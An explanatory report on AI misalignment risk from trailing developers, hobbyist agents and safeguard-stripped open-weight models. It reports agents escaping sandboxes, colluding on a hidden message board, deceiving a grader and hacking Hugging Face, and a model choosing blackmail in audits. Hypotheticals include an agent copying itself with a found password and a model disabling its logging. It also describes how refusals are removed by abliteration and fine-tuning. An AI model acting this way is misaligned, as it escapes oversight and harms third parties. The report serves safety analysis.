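# Careless developers, home-built agents and modified open-weight models as a source of AI misalignment risk

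## What is the risk outside the leading AI companies, and is it accident or misuse?

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims its developer and user did not intend. The harm may be slight, as when a coding assistant deletes a failing test so that the program looks finished. At the extreme is loss of control, where the people responsible for an AI system can no longer correct it or shut it down. Most research on these dangers assumes that the developer is one of the few companies building the most capable ("frontier") models, and that it wants its systems to stay under control. *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models*, a post from early 2025, says that nearly all work on controlling AI assumes an organisation that has some baseline interest in control and will take basic precautions.

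Many people outside the leading AI companies build, run and modify capable AI systems. Some have no safety staff, and some don't know that safety tests are worth running. The risk is that one of these people accidentally loses control of a system that can do a great deal of harm.

### Weights, safeguards and agents

The model behind a chatbot consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are set during training. Some companies keep their models closed, which means the weights stay on the company's servers and customers send requests to them. Other companies publish the weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters anyone on the internet can download, and adds that users can then modify it without restriction. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how to govern open-weight AI, points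 out that a developer cannot recall weights after releasing them.

A common way to modify a model is fine-tuning, which means training it further on a small dataset to change its behaviour. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its own contracts so that it drafts in the house style. Fine-tuning costs a tiny fraction of what the original training cost, and anyone can do it without permission if the model's weights are open.

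Developers use safeguards to limit a model's harmful behaviour. They train the model to refuse certain requests. On their own service, they also filter inputs and outputs, ban abusive accounts and have staff monitor use, but these measures don't cover copies run by people who download the weights. The trained refusals remain in the downloaded model, but *Beyond the Binary* notes that users can get past them by fine-tuning or by jailbreaking (wording a request so that the model fails to refuse).

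An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser, a command line or an email account, in a loop, so it can take many steps with little supervision. A chatbot with a bad aim can only write text that somebody then has to act on, whereas an agent can act on the aim itself. The companion report to the Singapore Consensus describes agents as a rapidly growing source of risk, and the events of 2026 support this. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into other companies. One victim was Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. Pazzanese (2026) reports in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* that by October, rogue agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had breached hundreds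 of corporate and government systems in the United States and Australia. These companies employ safety teams, and there is no obvious reason why someone with a comparable model and no safety team should do better.

### The follower, the hobbyist and the modifier

A careless follower is a developer behind the frontier that intends no harm but takes too few precautions for how dangerous its system is. For example, a company of two hundred people might build a model as capable as the best models of nine months ago. In a test shortly before launch, the model switches off the logging on its own server because the logs slow it down. An engineer asks for six weeks to investigate, but the company has a funding round in three weeks, so it adds a line to the model's instructions forbidding the behaviour and launches on time.

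Hobbyists who build agents use models that others have trained. For example, a student might install an open-weight model on a rented server, give it an email account and a prepaid card, tell it to make an online shop profitable, and go hiking for a week without phone signal. On the second day, the card runs low and the server rental is about to lapse. Because the shop can't make money offline, the agent copies itself to a supplier's machine using a password it found in a badly secured file.

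A modifier is a person or firm that fine-tunes or otherwise alters a model someone else trained. For example, a small firm that sells software to fraud investigators might find that the open-weight model it uses refuses to explain how frauds work. The firm fine-tunes the model on four thousand questions and answers until the refusals stop, confirms that it now answers questions about fraud well, and uploads it for others to use. Nobody checks what else the fine-tuning changed. Several thousand people download the model, and some of them turn it into an agent.

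These cases can overlap in a single system. The student could easily be running the fraud firm's version of the hurried company's model, which would make it hard to say who was responsible for an accident.

### The usual inference

People who write about AI policy tend to sort AI's dangers by whether anyone intended the harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, described the division into misuse and accident as the prevailing approach. In their account, misuse is the unethical use of AI, most clearly by malicious people, while accidents are harms from systems that behave in unintended ways. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, still separate malicious use from malfunctions, which include loss of control, and add a category for systemic risks such as effects on the labour market.

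The labels "misuse" and "accident" suggest different remedies. Zwetsloot and Dafoe observe that talk of misuse directs attention to a malicious individual's motives, incentives or access, while talk of accidents directs it to an engineer's patience, competence or caution. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a table that matches harms to remedies in the same way. Against intentional harm it lists identity checks on customers, disruption of malicious users, stronger security and treatment of AI as a dual-use technology (one with both civilian and military uses). Against unintentional harm it lists accountability mechanisms and the analysis of failures, neither of which concerns who has access to the model.

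In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner rejects the argument that the only way to manage misuse risk is to keep models with dangerous capabilities out of most people's hands. She finds the argument's premises basically right. They are that AI is getting better at coding and scientific research, and that at some point those skills could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new bioweapon. The argument also assumes that the world contains enough terrorists that some will try, that present defences would not reliably stop them, and that a single success could kill thousands or millions.

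The argument about accidents is that only the most capable systems could cause a catastrophe by escaping control. Few companies can build such systems, and those companies do not want to lose control of them, so it is enough to ensure that they take proper care. The resulting rule of thumb is to constrain the few frontier developers if the danger is misalignment in the hands of well-meaning developers, and to deny most people access if the danger is misuse by malicious people.

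### Many actors, no malice

The rule holds only if accidental harm comes from a few large developers. In the hypothetical examples, nobody intends any damage, so each is an accident, but rules for frontier developers would not cover any of them.

The company of two hundred people may well fall below the threshold of a frontier law, since such laws apply only to the largest developers. The student has no training run for a regulator to inspect. The developer of a closed model could have monitored the student's use and shut the account, but no one else can do this with the student's copy of an open-weight model. The original developer of the fraud firm's model may have followed every rule, but it ran its safety tests on the model before the firm changed it. Such modifications are not rare. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk from November 2025, Casper estimated that about 7,000 models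 have labels advertising a lack of safeguards, though that count includes both weak and strong models.

The more actors there are, the more likely it is that at least one loses control of a system. Suppose, for illustration, that each actor has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so each year, independently of the rest. With five developers, the chance that at least one loses control is about 0.5 per cent (1 − 0.999⁵). With five thousand, it is above 99 per cent (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰). Independence is a doubtful assumption, because thousands of agents may share one model and its faults, and losing control of an agent that runs a web shop is far from a catastrophe. Still, more caution from one of the five thousand would hardly change the total risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had this sort of situation in mind when they argued for a "structural" view of risk alongside accident and misuse, because changing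 one person's behaviour often leaves the level of danger about the same.

One careless actor might be enough to cause a catastrophe. The team at AI Safety Fundamentals, which writes introductory material on the field, says some researchers argue that a single well-intentioned organisation could permanently disempower humanity by deploying a highly capable misaligned system, or that a small fraction of all businesses could do so by each deploying a less capable one. The argument depends heavily on how capable the systems are, and those researchers have in mind something more capable than an agent that can run a web shop.

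That dependence is also the best defence of the accident half. *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* reports conversations with control researchers in August 2024, most of whom worried much less about open models than about the leading companies. They reasoned that dangerous behaviour will show up first in closed models, which are the most capable, and that the gap between closed and open models will give the world time to react. Developers will then stop releasing comparable open models, or governments will make them stop. If so, nobody outside the leading companies will ever hold a model capable of escaping control, and the student and the fraud firm will be no more than a nuisance.

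The post gives this position a name, "Loss of Control is Mainly a Labs Problem", and raises four objections to it:

- Companies may keep a serious incident to themselves. Even Anthropic, whose promises were probably the strongest at the time, had undertaken to publish summaries only for models it had deployed.
- Researchers have no agreed threshold for what would count as a serious sign.
- A developer that believes in open release may carry on regardless, and one is enough, because the public needs only one powerful open model to run the full risk.
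- Governments have made no commitment to step in.

The worry about secrecy has since had a limited test. The attack on Hugging Face became public within weeks, and OpenAI published its own account. But the victim was outside OpenAI and could have disclosed the attack anyway. Outsiders wouldn't see a model misbehave in a closed test, so the disclosures of 2026 are only modest evidence that companies would report such behavior. The objection about the lone developer seems stronger because it applies even if everyone acts in good faith.

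### Separating intent from care

*Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the word "accident" ordinarily suggests that nobody foresaw the harm and nobody was negligent. Other forum members defended the distinction. One of them, Rob Bensinger, suggested asking more clearly whether the people who turned the system on wanted the outcome.

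Asking whether harm was intended is useful, but it doesn't show how much care the person took. The company that overruled its engineer and the student who had never heard of the problem both fall under unintended harm. Formal classifications have the same gap. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a large database of risks from earlier taxonomies, codes each entry by who or what causes the harm and by whether the cause is intentional. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) adds a "partially intentional" class and acknowledges that intent is sometimes hard to establish, but the added class still describes only intent. It helps to divide the unintended cases further by how much care the person took.

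The table should also include people who order an agent to do damage as a joke, as the owner of the 2023 agent ChaosGPT apparently did by telling it to destroy humanity.

| | What the person wants and knows | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Intended harm** | Wants the damage | A terrorist who plans an attack with a model's help |
| **Known risk accepted** | Does not want the damage, knows it could happen, goes ahead | The follower that launches over its engineer's warning; a joker who suspects the agent might manage something |
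| **Risk not understood** | Does not want the damage and does not see it coming | The student with the web shop; the fraud-software firm; a joker who is sure that nothing can happen |

The joker is hard to classify. The instruction looks like misuse, but by Bensinger's test it is an accident, because the joker does not want humanity destroyed. It is not quite misalignment either, since the agent does what the instruction says. For practical purposes, the joker still belongs with the careless, because the result is an autonomous system with a harmful aim, whose owner did not take the danger seriously and would pass a check for malicious intent.

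The other placements depend on details of the stories. A follower that never ran the logging test would drop to the bottom row, and the fraud firm would move up if it had read about how fine-tuning can affect a model's other behaviour. Public debate has paid little attention to either row. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, a meeting on openness and safety in AI, observes that the debate on open AI has so far dealt mostly with intentional harms. It counts users who "unknowingly misuse the system" under unintentional harm, implying that accident and misuse can overlap.

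### Ignorance, negligence and conviction

People skip precautions for different reasons, and the reason affects what might change their minds.

The simplest case is ignorance, where the person does not know that the risk exists, as with the student and the fraud firm. Ignorance need not mean stupidity. AI Safety Fundamentals lists misjudgment first among the reasons why well-meaning organisations might deploy something dangerous, because the consequences of deploying AI are hard to assess and the arguments about them are hard to follow.

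Negligence here means knowing of a risk and taking it anyway to save effort or money. (Lawyers would often call this recklessness, and use "negligence" for failing to notice a risk one should have noticed.) Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe a real case involving an older kind of AI. When one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in early 2018, commentators at first blamed the vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an over-sensitive one would make the car look worse than competitors' cars. They felt they had to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Nobody wanted a death, but the engineers knew the brake was there to prevent crashes.

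AI developers face the same incentives that produced that decision. As AI Safety Fundamentals points out, a company that cuts corners to deploy first gets all of the gain but bears only a small part of the added risk to the world. Companies behind the leaders have even less to lose if they expect the winner to take everything.

Some people act out of conviction: they have heard the warnings and think the risk is unreal, or real but worth taking. In an essay quoted in *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models*, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, addressed the fear that models might replicate themselves or pursue goals that harm humanity. He wrote that for such unintentional harm, open source "should be significantly safer since the systems are more transparent" and many people can scrutinise them. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), published by the machine-learning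 teaching group fast.ai, argues instead that people who hold the full version of a powerful model have far more power than those who can reach it only through a restricted service, and that if AI becomes enormously powerful, a world in which very few hold the full version cannot last.

These arguments may be right. Calling a developer careless because of them assumes that the precautions were warranted, which the developer denies. But a developer who is sincerely wrong about the danger releases the same model as one who never thought about it, and may do so with more energy. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview from July 2025, Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, rejects the common picture of an AI race in which everyone would like to slow down but nobody dares to. He says too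 many of the participants want to race. If he is right, an agreement that removed the competitive pressure would help with negligent developers but wouldn't change the behavior of those convinced that the precautions are unwarranted. Better information would mostly influence developers who don't know about the risks.

People who act out of conviction can belong in different rows of the table. Some think the risk is worth taking, so they have accepted a known risk. Others think there is no risk. If the risk is real, they have failed to understand it, and they will be much harder to teach than the student.

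### Carelessness that serves someone else's malice

A careless release can also arm a person who does intend harm. The fraud firm's uploaded model explains frauds to anyone, fraudsters included.

Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Stephen Casper and colleagues, in October 2026. A pre-mortem supposes that a failure has happened and works back to its causes. This one examines how specific mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments may contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It also sketches two hypothetical attacks and makes nine predictions that events could prove false. In an interview with Pazzanese, Casper defined a major event as a terrorist attack that kills or seriously injures over 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage, thresholds similar to those in some frontier AI laws. Casper expects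 the model involved to be either a closed frontier model with poor safeguards or an open-weight model.

This is a forecast, since no such attack has yet occurred. It is also broad, because it excludes only closed models with good safeguards. Investigators would correctly record such an attack as misuse, with the attacker in the top row of the table. But the forecast also draws attention to the developer that released the model without proper safeguards, or the website that kept hosting it, which would be in one of the lower rows. A policy based only on the attacker's intent would overlook these developers and websites, even though they may be few, easy to find and willing to act differently.

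There is some evidence that weak safeguards are common. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (October 2026) reports that three in five models failed a safety test by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism, though a failed test does not show how much a real attacker would have gained. According to the Combating Terrorism Center's commentary *Guardrails Under Test* (July 2026), American agreements on testing models before release cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, but there seem to be no plans to measure systematically how leading models respond to requests for help with terrorism in general. The commentary also raises the question of whether developers should release capable models without robust guardrails.

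## How far behind are other developers, and how careful are they?

The view that loss of control is mainly a problem for the leading companies depends on their lead time, which is how long a new frontier capability takes to reach other developers or open-weight models. Most estimates from 2026 put it between three and seven months.

### Three months or seven

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models from different years on a common scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked for the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the newer Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

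In cybersecurity the lead looks about twice as long. According to *Open-weight models*, a running collection of findings by the research group Epoch AI, the top open-weight model in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It scored at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

Several other groups have estimated the gap. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both tested GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3. AISI's results are in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and CAISI's are in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* pools results from 17 benchmarks (standard sets of test problems).

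| Estimate | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open-weight model that day | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 on short hacking tasks | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 on long simulated attacks | just under 7 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability | 6 |
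| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cybersecurity | 4 |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 |

The estimates differ partly because they were made at different times. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, Raschka's method gave a gap of 64 days. The gap then grew by one day each day because no better open-weight model appeared. Epoch AI's cyber figure predates the release.

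The choice of tests makes a bigger difference. Open-weight models look much closer to the frontier on public benchmarks than on private ones, probably because some of the public questions, or very similar ones, end up in the training data. GLM-5.2 may be an example. Z.ai placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 for coding, but it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had built and kept private.

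The lag also depends on the kind of task. GLM-5.2 was further behind on AISI's simulated attacks, which require an agent to work through a whole network over many steps, than on its short tasks, which each check a particular skill. But CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in cyber ability than in general ability, so these results don't show that open-weight models are especially weak at hacking. The frontier itself may have changed since then. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in cyber ability in April 2026, with the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and warned that its four-to-seven-month figure could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would match them. The longer lag that Epoch AI reported in October is consistent with open-weight models not having done so yet.

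All these estimates measure the lag from the date a closed model becomes public. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the lag behind their in-house models is probably longer. The estimates also leave out trailing developers that keep their weights closed, like the hypothetical company of two hundred people.

A model that trails the frontier by months can still be dangerous. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. In August 2025 Epoch AI also found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year or less. The student with the web shop could therefore run a model roughly as capable as last year's frontier at home, and a newer one on a rented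 server.

### Weak refusals

Outsiders who test followers' models have mostly checked whether the models refuse harmful requests. Weak refusals mainly raise the risk of misuse, because a criminal can get help with a break-in. For accidents, the greater worry is a model that starts a break-in nobody asked for.

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. It first sent the model 30 openly malicious cyber requests, and the model refused most of them, even when CAISI added a publicly known jailbreak. CAISI then gave the model ten agent tasks that each required developing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), and the model refused none of them. The model also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models in the comparison, though less often than other Chinese models. Z.ai, the model's developer, had not published any safeguard results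 of its own.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a starker result from a test by the nonprofit SaferAI, in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks. The two results are compatible if the model reacts more to a stated bad intention than to a dangerous task, which is how CAISI interprets its own cyber results. AISI also found that safeguards hardly interfered with its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model.

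In July 2026, shortly before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly assessed the model. They used ExploitBench, which contains 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. A model earns partial credit for each stage it completes towards a full exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target, while the strongest models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

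The institutes also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It got to step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended business networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real one might be harder to attack.

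Kimi K3's safeguards never prevented it from attempting these attacks. This is weak evidence of how much more careful the American companies are, because the institutes had switched off the outer safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability. The public versions of those models have outer safeguards, which a downloaded copy of Kimi K3 lacks.

### Signs of misalignment

The main evidence on misalignment in Kimi K3 is an audit by one person, *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026). Agarwal noted that the model was released with an official assessment of its capabilities but not of how it tends to behave. Agarwal ran the model 100 times through each of three fictional scenarios, in which it could blackmail someone, leak information or cause a death.

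The audit ran Kimi K3 in two ways. On Moonshot's own service, with reasoning on and the company's filter active, the model chose blackmail in 4 per cent of runs. On another company's servers, with reasoning off and no filter, it did so in 22 or 26 per cent, depending on how Agarwal scored the answers. Kimi K3 never leaked information or caused a death. In the same scenario, OpenAI's older GPT-4o chose blackmail in 13 per cent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 98 per cent.

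Other measures differed just as sharply between the two set-ups. On a test of honesty under pressure, Kimi K3 scored 0.94 on Moonshot's service and 0.508 without the filter and reasoning. When Agarwal asked it to persuade people to undermine human control of AI, it tried in 7 per cent of cases on Moonshot's service and in 95 per cent on the other set-up. The set-ups differed in host, filter and reasoning, so nobody can tell which of these caused the gaps.

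Kimi K3 also usually recognised that it was in a test. Agarwal read 100 of its reasoning records by hand and found that it mentioned being in a test in every one. In 42 it named the kind of test, and in 53 it mentioned Anthropic, which had developed the scenarios. A model that knows it is in a test may behave better than it would elsewhere, so Kimi K3's low blackmail rate is only mildly reassuring. DeepSeek V4 Pro fits that explanation, since it mentioned a test in just 1 per cent of cases. GPT-4o fits less well, because it never mentioned a test and still chose blackmail far less often than DeepSeek V4 Pro.

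The audit does show that a model can have good refusals without good aims, or the reverse. On a standard set of jailbreaks, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the hardest of the four models to get harmful answers from, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the easiest. Their order on blackmail was the reverse, so someone who used refusal scores to judge the danger of an accident would have picked the wrong model.

These results deserve less weight than those on refusals, where two government institutes and a nonprofit found weak safeguards in several Chinese models, with broadly similar results. Agarwal worked alone, Moonshot had not yet replied to the findings, and each run was a single answer without tools, so the models described actions rather than taking them. Even at face value, the figures don't show that followers' models are generally more misaligned than those of the leading companies. One follower's model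 did far worse than GPT-4o, and the other did better or worse depending on the set-up.

### What developers publish about their precautions

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, grades companies on their safety practices twice a year. In the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that Anthropic came first in five of six areas in the assessment, which covered transparency, governance and safety frameworks (companies' published plans for testing their models and deciding what to do if they prove dangerous). Anthropic's overall grade was only a C+, according to *调查：顶尖AI企业安全表现不佳 榜首Anthropic评级仅C+* (2026) in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao.

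Even the companies ranked highest in the index score low. Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reports that the same index found the industry as a whole fails to deal with threats to humanity's existence. The index covers only nine companies, so it leaves out nearly every small developer, including most that might qualify as careless followers.

The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies, including Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to 31 of the models, and that only nine of those had the result available by launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models.

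The companies may have tested many of these models privately, but someone deciding whether to build an agent on one of them can't use private tests. The count also goes back to 2021, when models were far less capable, and covers only Chinese companies, so it can't show whether American companies behind the leaders do better.

Lack of money can't be the whole explanation. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, and CAISI put its market value at $65 billion in July 2026. The company isn't indifferent to safety either, since Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that it delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights while it completed safety work. A developer is not necessarily careless because it is behind the frontier or publishes weights.

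Incident reports are harder to compare, because companies can report only the incidents they notice. The fullest report of 2026 came from OpenAI, and it shows that a leading company can miss a problem for a long time.

### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

OpenAI (2026) first admitted on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face. It published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. The same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which reports what they found in six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to control them.

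The trouble began in May, when OpenAI was using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, to train several research models that it did not intend to release. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. Many of them were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another, but they shared a server from which they could install software. On 12 May an agent left a note there asking the others for a missing file, and agents gradually came to use the server as a message board. On 26 May an agent used the server to reach the internet.

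A team at OpenAI saw some of this in late May, but those who led the security response in July did not know what it meant. On 4 July, the agents' activity took the server down. Security staff removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the server, which also erased the message board. OpenAI then resumed testing.

The next test was ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent has to break into software and bring back a hidden string of characters as proof. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full ability, so it had weakened their refusals and left off the safeguards that protect its customers. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and some tasks were impossible because the software's flaw couldn't be used to break in.

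On 8 July an agent with an impossible task started a new message board. About 1,200 agents found it and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over the next five days. Within hours they worked out how to produce the hidden strings without doing the tasks. But some had read the published description of ExploitGym and believed a grader would check how they got the strings, so the group set out to deceive the grader. One agent organised the work of hundreds of others. Some acted as recruiters, pressing agents that were running out of budget to give up their own tasks for the sake of an experiment.

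The agents were trying to find details of the grader on Hugging Face. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face passwords left exposed on the internet. By the next day, agents were running their own code on the company's servers, and about 700 joined the attack. They obtained a limited amount of private data and access to the company's internal messaging.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack as outside their assignment and joined anyway, mostly to help the group. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents already established on the board took part soon after the attack began. OpenAI describes one that hesitated, reasoning, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm." Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the hesitant agent carried on. A few others refused and left the board.

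Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and disclosed the break-in three days later, without knowing whose agents they were. By then the agents had turned back to OpenAI's network, where they gained full control of a research cluster. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm only on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had cut them off. The agents had tried hard to defeat a check that OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

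OpenAI attributes the incident partly to the models' training, which had reinforced complicated forms of cheating, and partly to gaps in its own precautions. It had monitors, programs that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run them on these tests. When it later ran its current monitors on the records, it found they would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also found that the instructions and software that surround a model in ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

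Nobody outside the company has confirmed those last two findings. OpenAI set the scope of the outside investigation, which excluded the events in training, the later attack on OpenAI's network and the company's handling of the incident. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report, although the investigators say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. To examine about 1,300 very long records, they relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable. About 7 per cent of the records contained entries that the agents had falsified, all on a small scale as far as the investigators could tell.

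OpenAI had another escape that month. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that a day before the announcement, the company had described pausing another unreleased model, which had left its sandbox and posted to GitHub. Defense One (2026) mentions a July breakout involving Anthropic, the company at the top of the safety index. In September, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that AI companies could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments.

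### Would a smaller developer do worse?

One reason to think so is that OpenAI had a security team, working monitors and staff who had seen early signs of the problem, and it still learned of the attack after the victim did. OpenAI's mistake was leaving a monitor off, but a company that has never built one has none to turn on. OpenAI could also afford to respond to the attack. It paused some training, kept its largest planned run on hold, moved staff to safety work and gave the outside investigators about $400,000 worth of computing credits. Z.ai could pay for a similar investigation. The company with a funding round in three weeks probably could not, and the delay might hurt it more than the expense.

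On the other hand, a small developer would struggle to reproduce this accident. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, told them to hack, weakened their refusals and given some of them impossible tasks. Few developers behind OpenAI have the computing power for that. A careless one might not run such tests, so it would avoid an escape during testing, but its customers would be the first to find out how the model behaves when it cannot complete a task.

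Some of those customers would be running it in conditions a little like OpenAI's test. GLM-5.2 refused none of CAISI's exploit tasks as released, so its users don't need to weaken its safeguards to get an agent that will hack. People who run downloaded weights also have no company monitoring them, and they may not add anything like the instructions and software that made OpenAI's models much safer in ChatGPT. They don't yet have a model as capable as the one that led the attack, but OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. If the cyber lag of six to seven months holds, a comparable model would arrive in January or February 2027, counting from July 2026. It may well arrive later, because the lag is measured from the release of a public model and OpenAI's was private.

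Developers that trail OpenAI also have the advantage of being able to read about its mistakes. Several of the remedies are easy to copy, such as rewarding agents for stopping when a task is broken or giving someone clear authority to halt a test. But a developer convinced that the problem is only OpenAI's is unlikely to adopt them.

A shortage of similar reports from smaller companies would not show that they are doing better. If the agents had stayed within OpenAI's own network, the first alarm would still have come on 19 July, more than two months after the first note on the message board. A company without that alarm might not have noticed anything to report.

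## What happens to a model's safeguards and aims when someone modifies it?

The danger from a modified model depends on whether it has lost only its safeguards or has also acquired different aims.

### What a modifier can change

A downloaded copy already lacks the safeguards that the developer runs outside the model. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that users can trivially disable it. The developer also can't correct a mistake in copies that people have already downloaded. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, then went back to the earlier version after outside testers found that the update flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading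 over 3 million times a month.

Besides refusals, the weights encode deeper dispositions, such as whether the model tells the truth, lets people correct it or shut it down, or takes access that nobody gave it. Few people who modify a model want to change these. The fraud-software firm, for example, wants the model to answer questions about fraud and otherwise stay the same.

For accidents, the deeper dispositions matter most, and refusals are a poor guide to them, as Agarwal's audit showed.

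### Why refusals are easy to remove

A model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict enormous amounts of text. In a much shorter stage called post-training, the developer turns it into an assistant that declines certain requests. *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good*, a post for people in biosecurity policy, describes refusals as a thin layer of behaviour on top of knowledge that stays in the weights. The fraud-software firm's model had already learned how frauds work, so the firm only had to stop it from declining to explain them.

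Some people remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it. Others edit the weights directly, a method called abliteration. This works because refusing seems to depend on a small and fairly separate part of the model's internal activity. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that removing safeguards used to take time and deep expertise but has recently become far easier.

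The modifications do what their makers promise. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* tested 20 modified models on unsafe requests, such as those for election disinformation or criminal instructions. On average, unmodified models complied with 19.2 per cent of these requests and modified models with 80.0 per cent.

### How many models have lost their refusals

Casper got the figure of about 7,000 models by searching Hugging Face for two common labels in November 2025. Michigan Public reported that by May 2026 the site listed over 6,000 models altered by abliteration alone, up from about 600 in 2024.

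10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) gives a fuller count, for January 2024 to early March 2026. It found 12,360 Hugging Face repositories (pages that each hold a model or dataset) linked to the removal of safeguards. Of these, 8,164 held compressed copies of existing models, 3,471 held original modified models, and most of the rest held blends of several models. The number of distinct models without refusals is therefore closer to 4,000 than to 12,000, and Casper's 7,000 probably includes many copies too. The copies still matter because they keep a model available after a hosting site deletes the original.

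10a Labs counted about 89 new original modifications a month before November 2025 and about 338 a month over the next four and a half months, once modifiers could automate most of the work.

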